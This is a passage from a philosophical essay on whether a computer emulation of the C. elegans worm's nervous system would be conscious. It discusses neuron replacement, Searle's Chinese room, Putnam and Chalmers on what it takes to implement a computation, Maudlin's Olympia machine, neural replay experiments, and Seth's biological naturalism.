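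The dancing qualia argument has the same problem. An experimenter could install a backup for 30 of the worm's neurons and switch repeatedly between the neurons and the backup. The worm's discomfort might come and go without the worm noticing, but a worm that makes no judgements about its experience would not notice such a change even with all its own neurons in place.

The objection to sudden disappearance is stronger because it concerns laws of nature rather than self-knowledge, but it too is weaker for a worm than for a human. Chalmers's example was a rich field of experience vanishing at one step, whereas a worm's experience, if it has any, may be close to the minimum. Birch thinks it reasonable to hold that a sharp boundary separates no experience from an extremely simple kind, which Ginsburg and Jablonka compare to white noise. Someone who accepts such a boundary already accepts that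 experience can go from almost nothing to nothing in one step, although it would still be odd for that step to come at the 140th neuron rather than the 141st.

The human version of the thought experiment gains a lot from having a subject who can argue, which a worm cannot do. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) imagines replacing the neurons of Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed integrated information theory and who rejects functionalism. After the replacement, he still insists that he is conscious. Somebody then tells him that his neurons have been replaced, which puts pressure on him to give up either his claim to be conscious or his rejection of functionalism.

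So the argument loses most of its force when applied directly to the worm. Someone who thinks the silicon worm feels nothing no longer has to accept that a case like Joe's is possible, but this doesn't make their view any more likely to be true.

### What a functionalist can reply

The best reply is that Premise 1 is supposed to be a general law, so it should be tested on people, who can judge their experiences. Physicists likewise test a law where they can measure its effects and then apply it where they can't. If material makes no difference to experience in a human brain, it would be strange for it to make a difference in a worm.

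A second reply appeals to evolution, but it doesn't show that a copy would keep the worm's experience. Birch thinks consciousness looks like an adaptation, which suggests that it does something. Functionalists can argue that if a worm's discomfort helps to turn it away from danger, the discomfort should not be able to fade while the turning stays exactly the same. However, a chip might do the work of a feeling without being one, just as a mechanical pump can do the work of a heart without being made of muscle. The reply counts against the idea that experience does nothing, which most opponents of functionalism don't hold.

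The functionalist therefore has to rely on the human argument, which the philosopher Ned Block thinks begs the question. According to Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the objection is that if experience depends on the material, the operation would change the patient's experience, and the patient might not notice. Chalmers says that Joe's mind is working properly because its organisation is intact. According to Mogensen, Block answers that Joe's introspection is misfiring badly, and that one cannot define a healthy mind by its organisation when the dispute is about whether organisation is enough.

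Chalmers relies on the observation that rational people judge their experiences fairly well. He never offered a proof, so this objection doesn't completely refute his argument. But that pattern has been observed only in people whose brains are made entirely of neurons, so it is weak evidence about someone whose brain is half silicon.

Mogensen offers critics a reply that does not require Joe to be mistaken about his experience. Suppose that experience is a pattern of brain activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, it becomes indeterminate whether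 Joe has the vivid experience or none, but he never has a dull experience that he takes for a vivid one.

This answer depends on two controversial assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, and the second is that parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Without the second, a surgeon who replaced only Joe's visual neurons might leave him blind and unaware of it. A critic could drop the second assumption for a worm, since a worm that lost one part of its experience would hold no false belief about it.

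### A nation of people and a hall of 302

Block had already raised a different problem for functionalism in 1978. He imagined the population of China organised so that people, communicating by radio, play the roles of neurons and together control a body. If organisation is enough for experience, the nation should have experiences of its own in addition to those of its members, a conclusion Block found bizarre.

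A hall of 302 people could simulate the worm's nervous system by hand. Each person keeps track of one neuron's voltage, collects numbers from the people whose neurons connect to it, and works out the next voltage on a calculator. If each step takes a minute, the 10,000 steps in one simulated second take about a week. It is hard to believe that this group as a whole would feel a worm's discomfort at fructose over several weeks.

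Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to believe that a mass of neurons feels anything, and yet it does. He also extends the replacement argument to a case where tiny people replace a person's neurons one by one, and argues that the same problem about Joe arises. The first reply is fair, because intuition is a poor guide to which physical systems are conscious.

 

The second reply is less useful for the hall, because the replacement argument is weak for a worm. A functionalist who thinks the computer copy would keep whatever experience the worm has should probably think the same of the hall, unless speed matters or the 302 people leave out something the computer includes.

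### How much of the worm's organisation matters

Premise 1 applies only to systems that match "at a fine enough grain". Chalmers means in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he expects that whole neurons will usually be fine enough. The chips in his replacement argument give the same outputs as a neuron for the same inputs, but they needn't copy how the neuron produces those outputs. If the argument works, events inside a neuron matter to experience only through their effects on other cells; otherwise, they might also matter directly.

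Birch thinks organisation varies continuously in scale, from connections between large brain regions down to events within single neurons, and that changing the material always changes some of the small-scale organisation. He accepts that the small scale may matter, but he also wants people to take seriously what he calls large-scale computational functionalism. On this view, a system needs only the right general architecture, such as a global workspace, to be conscious, and its exact algorithms and hardware could both be very different from a brain's.

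The view at the other extreme is that the relevant organisation lies below the level of the neuron, perhaps in its biochemistry. Mandelbaum (2022) calls this subneural functionalism in *Everything and More*.

| View | What a copy must reproduce | What follows for a cell-by-cell copy of the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale computational functionalism | The general architecture | It has more detail than it needs, but the worm may lack the architecture |
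| Neuron-level functionalism | How each neuron affects the others and changes with use | It keeps the worm's experience if it is faithful |
| Subneural functionalism | Some of the processes inside neurons | It may lose the experience even if it behaves correctly |

On the large-scale view, experience is easy to copy, but the worm is less likely to have any. Nobody has found a workspace in the worm, so somebody who holds this view should set $k$ high and $w$ low. Their estimate of $P$ can then be low even if they don't doubt that a computer could have experience.

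*Is the mind a program?* sets two conditions for a level of description that an ordinary computer could use to simulate a mind. It must be simple enough to run, and it must be causally closed, which amounts to the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom require. The first condition is much easier to meet for the worm than for a human brain, which has 100 billion neurons. The same computer could do about 330 million times as much calculation for each of the worm's neurons as for each human one.

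The second condition is harder. If two worms had the same voltages in all their neurons, but only one had tyramine in the fluid around them, the two would respond differently to fructose, because tyramine makes ASH more sensitive. A model that tracks only voltages cannot predict this difference, though one that also tracks tyramine might. Weir warns that the worm's nervous system may be much less simple than its 302 neurons suggest, because complex processes inside the cells may affect how it works. Seth points out that engineers design computers with separate levels, whereas nothing required evolution to do the same. New mathematical measures of closure could help test how separate the levels are in the worm's neurons.

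### What a substitute neuron would have to do

Cao doubts that anything very different from a brain could have a brain's organisation, though she does not dispute that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. Besides adding up inputs and firing, a neuron changes its own future responses, exchanges chemicals with supporting cells called glia, and has to act at the right speed. Some neurons also signal with nitric oxide, which passes straight through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places.

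These jobs also depend on one another. Evolution tends to reuse whatever is already there, so a molecule that supplies a cell with energy may also carry signals. Cao gives the example of a brain's colour, which has no function. Even so, probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green brain with the same organisation is probably impossible.

In the worm, a chip replacing RIM would have to release tyramine, and one replacing ASH would have to respond to it. Other chips would need to make and detect neuropeptides, and a chip that did all this might resemble a cell.

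Chalmers answers part of this by arguing that if silicon can't reproduce what a neuron does, then no silicon system has the same organisation, so premise 1 doesn't apply to silicon. The principle still stands, but the argument about the copy then fails at premise 2.

Unlike the chips, a software copy does not have to handle real tyramine, because the neurons, the fluid and the tyramine are all simulated together. The main difficulties are then measurement and computing power. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation, so nobody is likely to simulate even a worm protein by protein. If a simpler description of each chemical's effects is enough, her objection is much less serious for the copy than for the chips.

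In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) questions whether "the same organisation" has a definite meaning. A chip might respond a millisecond late, and no fact determines how many milliseconds off a duplicate can be and still count as perfect. Systems are only more or less similar, and small differences add up as the surgeon replaces more neurons. Experience might then change a little at first and a lot later, and the patient's behaviour would change too.

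Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a chip needs only to do something the neuron might have done. Sandberg and Bostrom set the same standard for an emulation. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons change as they work, so small departures affect what the cell does later and compound over time. The noise in worms is considerable. Randi and colleagues found that the same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next. A copy could therefore differ a good deal from any particular worm and still behave like a worm. But it would also have to change with experience as worms do, which most existing models don't.

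Seth extends the objection to the cell's metabolism. He cites work suggesting that some of a neuron's spikes protect it from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. Such a spike would both carry a signal and help keep the cell alive. A functionalist can answer that a model could include the level of these compounds and fire at the right moments. The model would have no living cell to protect, but it takes a further argument to show that this matters to experience. Seth says that his objections undermine the assumption that the functionalist's view of silicon must be right, but do not disprove that view. He also thinks that we learn little about the actual world by imagining replacements that the laws of nature may forbid.

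### Mandelbaum on copying a whole brain

Mandelbaum asks whether a copy of someone's connectome would have that person's mind, including their experiences. He thinks the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Global workspace and higher-order theories define a conscious state by what it does, so a copy in another material could be conscious. Biological theories such as Block's tie consciousness to the machinery of neurons, so they rule out consciousness in such a copy.

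Mandelbaum then argues that the connectome leaves out too much. Serotonin, dopamine and many neuropeptides can change how a neuron behaves or silence a whole circuit, and in the worm they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs and hormones change people's moods without rewiring their brains. He concludes that we must accept either a biological theory of consciousness or subneural functionalism. The first would rule out a conscious copy on an ordinary computer, and the second could require so much detail that copying a human brain becomes unfeasible. He knows of no decisive argument against whole brain emulation but thinks serious scepticism is justified.

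His evidence against copying the wiring alone is strong, but it does not force that choice. A model can represent dopamine by its effects on each neuron's sensitivity without copying the chemistry inside the cell, and a neuron-level functionalist can accept such a model. A faithful copy would have to include those effects to respond as a worm does.

Mandelbaum also suggests that copies without feelings might have no desires, and so might never do anything. But a faithful copy of the worm would crawl towards food whether or not it felt hungry, because its simulated neurons would drive its simulated muscles. If subneural functionalism is right, the extra detail it requires would take less work to add for the worm than for any other animal.

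## Whether a computer that simulates a mind has one

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English, alone in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese writing. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he matches the shapes against the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any Chinese. A computer that follows the same rules does no more than the man does, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He did think that machines could think, because he took the brain to be a machine, and he thought that an artificial nervous system with the same causal powers would think too.

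A simulated worm doesn't follow rules for conversation, so it is closer to a case Searle discussed called the brain simulator reply. Suppose a program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The computer and the speaker seem to be doing the same thing, so it is hard to see why only one of them would understand Chinese. Searle responded by replacing the computer with a man operating water pipes. The man opens and closes valves according to a rulebook, each junction corresponds to a synapse, and the right answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. In his view, the program copies the brain's pattern of firing but not its power to produce a mind.

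Searle was writing about understanding, but the same argument could be made about experience. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, explains why it fails there. Suppose a man carries out by hand a program meant to produce a toothache. Nobody expects his own tooth to hurt. If there is a toothache, it belongs to a separate mind that his work creates, so his feeling fine doesn't show that there is no toothache. Even if Searle's man memorised the whole rulebook, his head might contain two minds. Maudlin can't understand how pulses of water in Searle's pipes could cause a toothache, but he understands no better how pulses in neurons do.

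### Storms and calculators

Searle also pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* adds that a simulated kidney doesn't filter blood. It may seem just as mistaken to expect a simulated feeling to be felt.

But some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, give the example of a program that imitates the logic gates of a desk calculator. When the program computes 2 + 2, it really adds the numbers. Digital currency is likewise real money, though a digital tikka masala is not a real meal. A simulated storm is not a real storm because the simulation leaves out the moving air and water, whereas addition consists of a pattern that the simulation keeps. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the storm comparison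 does not settle whether a simulated mind would be conscious, because it assumes that experience is like a storm in this respect.

Searle would also have rejected the calculator example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the view he called "weak AI", on which a computer's calculation is only as-if calculation. The "4" on the screen means four only to the person reading it. But this objection is about meaning, and other examples don't depend on anyone reading a screen. For example, a simulated thermostat wired to a heater really keeps a room warm.

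*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) also argues that simulated water should be judged by what it does inside the simulation, where it can make a simulated body float and dissolve simulated salt, and not by whether it wets the computer. This argument is less helpful for feelings. We know what it means for a body to float only within a simulation, but since a pain is either felt or not, it is unclear what it would mean for one to be felt only within a simulation.

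A living worm digests bacteria, which no program does, and works out whether a smell is getting stronger, which a program can do just as well. The dispute is about whether the worm's discomfort at fructose, if it feels any, is more like digesting bacteria or more like tracking a smell, and we can't settle that from either comparison.

### Simulated intelligence

Intelligence, in the sense of performance, is much more like addition. A program that finds the way out of a maze has found it, whether or not it felt anything. Searle himself granted that his desk adding machine could calculate. Chandaria and colleagues treat intelligence and consciousness as separate in principle, although they think many features that theories associate with consciousness would also help a system to be intelligent. Some people call something intelligent only if it understands what it is doing. In that sense, a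 simulation's intelligence is as uncertain as its consciousness.

A perfect copy of the worm would be exactly as intelligent as the original. It could not learn chess, and running it a thousand times faster would give it quicker reactions but no new abilities.

Simulating the copy's food makes little difference. The worm has to turn at the right moment as a smell gets stronger or weaker, and the copy solves the same problem whether the concentrations come from a file or from a sensor in a real dish, although it gets no nourishment from doing so. Existing models fall far short of such a copy. OpenWorm's standard simulation has no senses and its connections are fixed, so it has hardly any of the worm's intelligence.

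### What it takes to run a program

People who think the right computation produces experience have to say when a physical object carries out, or "implements", a computation. Hilary Putnam, who had once proposed functionalism, argued in 1988 that almost any object implements almost any computation, which would make the theory useless.

His argument is easiest to follow with a small circuit. Kanai and Ma describe one with two parts, which we can think of as neurons A and B. Each is either on (1) or off (0). At every tick of a clock, A takes the state that B just had, and B comes on if exactly one of A and a touch sensor $u$ was on:

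$$A_{t+1}=B_t,\qquad B_{t+1}=A_t\oplus u_t.$$

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". The whole behaviour of the circuit fits in a small table, where 10 means A is on and B is off.

| State now | Next state without a touch | Next state after a touch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 01 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 00 | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 |

If the circuit starts at 10 and nothing touches it, it alternates between 10 and 01. A touch stops the alternation, and another touch starts it again.

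Between 12:00 and 12:07, a stone can be described as going through the same states as the circuit. Putnam assumed that the stone's complete physical state never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps changing it slightly. We can therefore call all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "10", and all those in the second, fourth and sixth "01". The stone then goes through 10, 01, 10, 01, 10, 01, 10, just as the circuit does. Naming its states in a similar way would make the stone run the worm's nervous system, or a person's. Searle made a similar claim in 1990, when he said that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor Wordstar. If running the right program were enough for a mind, stones and walls would have minds.

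Chalmers (1996) answers in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the names describe only what happened to the stone on one occasion. To implement the circuit, an object must go into a state called 01 whenever it is in a state called 10 and nothing touches it, and it must likewise satisfy every other entry in the table. The story about the stone covers only two of the eight entries. Nobody has said which states of the stone are 00 and 11, or what would count as a touch. Even the two covered entries are unreliable, since a draught at 12:03 might have sent the stone into a state with no name.

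Chalmers shows that this requirement alone is not strict enough. Suppose a device just records, at each tick, whether something touched it. After the record "no, no, yes", a circuit that started at 10 would be at 00, so we can name that record "00" and name every other possible record in the same way. These names remain correct whatever touches come. If the device also produces the right outputs, it counts as implementing the circuit, although it only keeps a list.

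Chalmers therefore adds that each part of the computation must correspond to a separate part of the object. One part of the circuit is neuron B, and if an experimenter switches it on while the circuit is at 00, the alternation begins. The recording device has no such part. With 302 neurons instead of two, even if each could only be on or off, there would be about $8\times10^{90}$ possible states. Each would have to lead to the correct next state, and a stone will not meet that requirement by accident.

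The definition still admits a few imaginary machines. If every part of a machine stored a complete copy of the previous state of every other part, we could make the machine implement any computation by choosing suitable names for its states. But the machine would grow at each tick by a factor equal to its number of parts. One with 302 parts would be more than $10^{81}$ times its original size after 33 ticks. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude such machines, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

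One object can also implement several computations at once. Chalmers accepts this, and thinks that a computer running two suitable programs would have two minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks that such cases undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. They might mean that one nervous system has more than one mind, though they would not show that stones have minds.

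### One processor for 302 neurons

In a living worm, all the neurons change together. An ordinary processor updates them one at a time, so it has to use the old values until it has finished. Suppose the circuit is at 10, with A on and B off, and the processor updates A first, switching it off. If it then uses A's new value to update B, the circuit ends up at 00 instead of 01 and the rhythm stops. To prevent this, the program keeps two sets of values, calculates the new set from the old one, and then swaps them.

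A program written in this way makes the right transitions for every input. For example, if somebody changes the number for B, the number for A changes at the next tick. Programs sometimes move a number to another place in memory, which makes it harder to say which part of the machine is neuron B. Chalmers thinks a more flexible definition can deal with this, and Kanai and Ma count memory cells that a clock controls.

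The computation also does not depend on speed. Maudlin imagines a computer that completes one cycle every thousand years and lies in scattered pieces between cycles. It would still carry out the same computation, so a computational functionalist should say it has the same experience. Maudlin finds this exceedingly odd but cannot turn that reaction into an argument.

A worm emulation on an ordinary computer stores the cells' voltages as numbers that the processor reads and updates, whereas the voltages in a real worm act on one another directly. Computational functionalists consider this difference unimportant, but it matters a great deal if consciousness depends on the machine's physical structure, as integrated information theory implies.

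### Tables and unfolded circuits

A lookup table that listed every possible sequence of touches, and the circuit's output after each, could produce the right behaviour with no neurons. For ten ticks it would need 2,046 entries. For one second of a worm's life, at 10,000 steps a second and with a single on-off sensor, it would need more than $10^{3000}$, so nobody will ever build one.

Such a table would pass every behavioural test, but Kanai and Ma say it lacks the circuit's organisation. In the circuit, an experimenter can hold neuron B on and see what neuron A does next, but nothing in the table corresponds to holding B on. Anyone who thinks internal organisation matters to experience can therefore deny that the table has experiences.

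Kanai and Ma also consider an unfolded circuit, in which each tick has its own A and B, used only once. Signals run only forwards through the copies. The circuit gives the right outputs for as many ticks as it has copies, but holding B on throughout would mean interfering with every copy of B. On their account, it also lacks the original circuit's organisation, though they leave open whether this difference matters to experience.

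The worm program reuses the same memory cells, so it is more like the original circuit. But a programmer might set it to write each step's voltages to fresh memory to save a recording. That would bring it a little closer to the unfolded circuit, and it would be strange if saving a recording changed what the worm felt.

### Maudlin's machine

Chalmers's definition depends on what a machine would do with inputs it never receives. Maudlin had already argued in 1989 that what a machine would do with such inputs cannot affect what it feels now.

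Maudlin begins with an ordinary computer called Klara, which stores its data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Suppose that running a certain program on certain data gives Klara a toothache. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them on that run, using connected troughs wherever it visits the same one twice. A simple arm can now travel along the row and fill or empty each trough exactly as Klara did. The arm's movements don't depend on the data, so computational functionalists would agree that the arm carries out no interesting computation and has no toothache.

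Maudlin then attaches a jammed copy of Klara to each trough with a float and a chain. If a trough holds something unexpected, its float moves and frees the copy, which takes over from the arm. Given any data, the complete machine, which he calls Olympia, does what Klara would have done. But on the original data, no float moves and all the copies stand still.

Olympia runs the program but the arm alone does not, so a computational functionalist must say that Olympia has a toothache because of machinery that does nothing during the run. On this view, the toothache would disappear if the chains slowly rusted until they would snap when pulled, even though everything that happened during the run stayed the same. Maudlin thinks that what we experience at any moment depends only on the physical activity at that moment. He concludes that running the right program cannot be enough for consciousness,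 though he allows that a silicon brain, or even a hydraulic one, might be conscious.

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. A functionalist might similarly argue that Olympia does not run Klara's program. A single state of Olympia can consist of either the arm passing a certain trough or a freed copy of Klara turning its gears, and Chalmers's suggested rule about uniform mechanisms might exclude such a mixture. Chalmers does not make this argument, and says only that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment.

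A functionalist could instead accept that unused connections matter. But Maudlin imagines two recordings of a person's brain in which the same neurons fire at exactly the same times. Between the recordings, somebody cuts a synapse that played no part in either. The functionalist would have to allow that the person might have been conscious during the first recording but not the second, which is very hard to believe.

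Maudlin himself suggests that the activity itself must support the computation, with no help from idle parts. A worm emulation would meet this standard fairly well, because at every step the program calculates the current through every connection, including those that carry almost none. In the living worm, too, many synapses transmit continuously, so fewer of them are idle than in a brain that relies on spikes. The emulation therefore resembles Klara more than Olympia. Olympia is still a problem for computational functionalists' definition of computation, but they could revise the definition in a way that still covers the worm emulation.

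Maudlin thinks Olympia is also a problem for theories of intelligence. She would solve a problem intelligently with her spare machinery working and stupidly with it jammed, though she would solve it in the same way both times. This seems much less odd than the vanishing toothache. A student who has memorised one answer writes the same thing as a student who understands the subject, and we can tell them apart by changing the question.

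### Playing back a recording

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording every nerve impulse in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Equipment then forces each neuron to repeat its recorded impulses, regardless of what the other neurons are doing. This preserves the brain's activity but stops the neurons from responding to one another. Gidon, Aru and Larkum ask whether she sees green when she presses the button again.

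Suppose someone answers yes. The experimenters then block all the synapses, which doesn't change the firing because the equipment controls it. Next they cut out the visual cortex and play the recording to both it and the rest of the brain. There is no obvious reason to stop there, and they could keep dividing the brain until its neurons were scattered across the world, each still firing on schedule. Someone who thinks that only firing matters must say that the scattered neurons see green. Someone who answers no at the start must accept that exactly the same firing can occur with and without experience.

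Gidon and colleagues make a comparison that is awkward for people who think of experience as a bodily process like digestion. If equipment replayed a stomach's activity, including its muscle contractions and enzymes, the stomach would digest food. A heart whose activity was replayed would likewise pump blood. If replaying a brain's activity did not produce experience, experience would differ from digestion in at least one way, because it would depend on the cells causing one another to act.

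A computational functionalist can say that the scattered neurons see nothing, because they no longer respond to one another. The same argument applies to a saved recording of the worm emulation. While the emulation runs, each set of voltages comes from the one before, and a simulated touch would change the voltages that follow. When a computer plays back the file, the same numbers may appear in the same order, but a touch would not change them. Chalmers says much the same about a videotape of a person's life.

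Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects this reply. He argues that, over a limited period, any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a program on a particular run, and that what the system would have done in other circumstances cannot determine whether it is conscious. If he is right, a functionalist who grants experience to the emulation must also grant it to the recording and the stone.

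### A device that does nothing

A more recent version of the replay experiment is harder to answer. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a tiny visual system with five neurons. A green light made all five fire, and a red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the response to green and attached to each neuron a simulated device that would inject current only if the neuron's voltage departed from the recording.

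When Gidon and colleagues showed the network a red light, the devices supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it a green light, the devices injected no current, and the neurons drove one another in the usual way. But with the devices switched on, the network would have responded the same way to any other colour. Gidon and colleagues argue that this reduces its computation to one fixed sequence. If experience depended on computation, switching on devices that injected no current could change or end the experience. They take this paradox as evidence against computational functionalism.

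Functionalists can reply that the device's current is just another input, part of $I^{\text{ext}}$, the current from outside the network in the standard equation for a neuron's voltage. Each neuron still obeys that equation and can still respond to its neighbours, just as a worm can still crawl even while someone is holding it in place. The network therefore carries out the same computation under unusual conditions.

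Gidon and colleagues anticipate part of this. They admit that the device looks external, but they count it as part of the system because attaching it changes the network's overall responses. The disagreement is then about where the system ends, and functionalists need a principled way to decide that. This reply also has an odd consequence for the woman and the green light. During the first replay, her neurons still have their normal responses and are receiving overwhelming inputs, so she may see green after all. She would stop only when the experimenters blocked her synapses. That is consistent, since blocking them changes how the neurons respond to one another, but not everyone will find it believable.

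### Whether computation needs an observer

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, published by Google DeepMind, Alexander Lerchner (2026) revives the idea that computation exists only for an observer. He argues that physical processes are continuous, and that there is no computation until someone who already has experiences divides them into a limited set of meaningful states. He concludes that computation depends on consciousness and cannot produce it. He accepts that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, never because of its program. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that Searle held a similar view, and describes Lerchner's observer, the "mapmaker", as an agent that has a metabolism and can come to harm.

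If Lerchner is right, no amount of extra detail would make the worm emulation conscious. His premise is doubtful, though. Engineers decide that a high voltage in a memory cell counts as 1 and a low one as 0, but the rest of the chip responds one way to any voltage in the high range and another way to any voltage in the low range. It would keep doing so even if everyone forgot the code. Kanai and Ma hold that the states that matter for consciousness must be differences to which the system itself responds, not groupings that an observer finds convenient. Chalmers likewise holds that an observer can choose which true description of a machine to use but cannot make a description true.

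The modeller's labels, such as "voltage of RIM", depend on people, but computational functionalism doesn't need them, because on that view what matters is how the numbers change one another. This answers the claim that computation exists only relative to an observer, but it does not show that computation produces experience. Lerchner could still be right that a system's physical make-up determines whether it is conscious, but he would need a different argument.

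Another reason for doubt, given in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine*, is that anyone can inspect all of a computer's code, whereas a conscious being has a private inner life. But biologists hope to record every neuron in a living worm, and if the worm feels anything now, being recorded would hardly stop it from feeling. The computer scientist Drew McDermott observes that people have a similar intuition about living animals. Once biologists have mapped a very simple animal's nervous system, we can model what it does as a computation, and it then seems obvious that the animal has no experience. He thinks such intuitions mislead us about consciousness, and they are at least no more reliable about a simulated worm than about a living one.

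Kanai and Ma conclude that if experience depends on a system's causal organisation, then a simulation that really has this organisation has the experience too. They do not claim that every simulated brain is conscious, or that any existing computer is. Anyone who disagrees with their conclusion, they argue, should be able to name what is missing. Biological naturalists think they can, and they usually name life itself.

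## The case that consciousness needs living tissue

Anyone who argues that a simulated worm would not be conscious because it is not alive has to explain why life matters to experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has made one of the more serious attempts. His version of biological naturalism holds that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On this view, a program that isn't alive would not be conscious, even if it simulated a living worm that was.

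Seth's simplest argument in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is true but weak evidence, because all those creatures also have neurons and share distant ancestors, and until recently nothing lifeless did much that looked like thinking, so there were no lifeless candidates to consider. Seth admits that he has no "knock-down argument" that life is necessary for consciousness. The rest of his case is a chain of steps, some of which he supports much better than others.

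| Step | How well Seth supports it |
|---|---|
| What neurons do depends on chemistry and energy supply at many scales | Argued, from evidence about neurons |
| Nobody can cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is | Argued as likely, but open to measurement |
| What we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals | Taken from an influential theory |
| Emotions and moods are guesses that help to control the body | Proposed, to explain why they feel good or bad |
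| The same process of reducing errors reaches down into each cell's metabolism | Proposed, on the basis of disputed mathematics |
| Consciousness depends on being alive | Proposed |

### Programs that cannot leave their hardware

Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on any suitable machine and outlast any one of them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contrasts this with "mortal" computation, which depends so closely on one piece of hardware that it ends when the hardware does. Keeping software portable takes energy, because a machine has to keep correcting errors so that its 1s stay 1s. Brains use very little energy, so Seth argues that any computations they carry out are probably mortal.

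The worm's nervous system may be an example of mortal computation, since each worm's connection strengths presumably suit its particular cells. But a modeller could in principle measure one worm's synapses and cells together and copy both. Seth accepts that an ordinary computer might approximate a mortal computation, and leaves open whether the approximation would be good enough for experience. His argument about energy explains why there was no evolutionary pressure for minds to be portable, but it doesn't show that moving a mind to other hardware is impossible.

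Another difference is that a program can pause between steps, as Maudlin's slow computer does, whereas a living cell has to keep working or it decays. Seth adds that experience seems to flow rather than jump from state to state. The first contrast is less sharp for worms, because laboratories can freeze young worms and thaw them years later, and their nervous systems start working again. Films also seem to flow, although they consist of still pictures, so the apparent smoothness of experience is poor evidence that the process behind it is continuous.

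Seth also doubts that everything a brain does is computation. He borrows the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder's example of the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and move a valve to let in less steam. The governor controls the engine without calculating anything, and parts of a brain might work in a similar way. That gives us a reason to doubt that minds are programs. But nobody thinks the governor is conscious, and the example gives us no reason to think that minds have to be alive.

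Seth thinks an artificial system might be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense, and he does not require life to be based on carbon. *Steam-engine naturalism*, a commentary on his article, objects to his restricting consciousness to living things. It also objects that he rules out artificial consciousness, but this overstates his claim.

He also sees a contradiction in the hope of uploading a mind into a very detailed simulation. If the detail is necessary, he argues, then something other than computation probably matters, and a program cannot supply it. This does not follow, because the need for detail may show only that the relevant computation is finer-grained than people had hoped. A model of the worm needs tyramine, for example, but adding it just means copying another part of the computation.

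### Predictions about the body

Seth's positive argument starts from predictive processing, a group of theories in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects its guesses when the signals differ from its predictions. He thinks these guesses are what we experience.

Body temperature makes a simple example. Let $\mu$ be the temperature the brain expects, $s$ the temperature its sensors report and $x$ its best guess. With $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_s$ for the uncertainty of the expectation and of the sensors, the total error is

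$$F=\frac{(s-x)^2}{2\sigma_s^2}+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

Suppose that the brain expects 37 degrees, the sensors read 39, and both uncertainties are 1. Changing the guess can reduce the error only to $F=1$, which happens when the guess is 38. Sweating can reduce the error further by cooling the body. Once the sensors read 37, the best guess is also 37 and $F=0$.

Seth thinks that corrections of the second kind explain what is special about emotions. Vision mostly serves to find out what is where, so visual experience is of objects in space. Emotions and moods serve to keep the body in working order, so they feel good or bad. He suggests that beneath them all there may be a basic, shapeless feeling of being alive. This plausibly explains why experiences differ from one another, but it assumes a creature that already has experiences. A thermostat also corrects temperature towards a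 set value, but it presumably feels nothing.

Seth relies on the free energy principle to get from the body to the cell. Apart from some constants, $F$ is a simple case of what the principle's supporters call variational free energy. This quantity is never smaller than the "surprise" of a signal, $-\ln p(s)$, which is large when the signal is improbable. An animal can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it has to keep its surprise low on average. It cannot measure surprise directly, but it can reduce $F$. A cell also keeps itself within a narrow range by continually making its own parts and the membrane around them, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Seth proposes that the free energy in metabolism and the free energy in perception are in some physical sense the same thing.

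He acknowledges that the meaning of this equivalence is disputed. Free energy in metabolism is energy available to do work, measured in joules, whereas $F$ compares probabilities and has no units. One link between them is Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information uses at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At 20 degrees Celsius this is about $2.8\times10^{-21}$ joules. A brain therefore has to use energy to correct a guess. But the same minimum applies to a laptop, so this link cannot distinguish a worm from a computer that simulates it.

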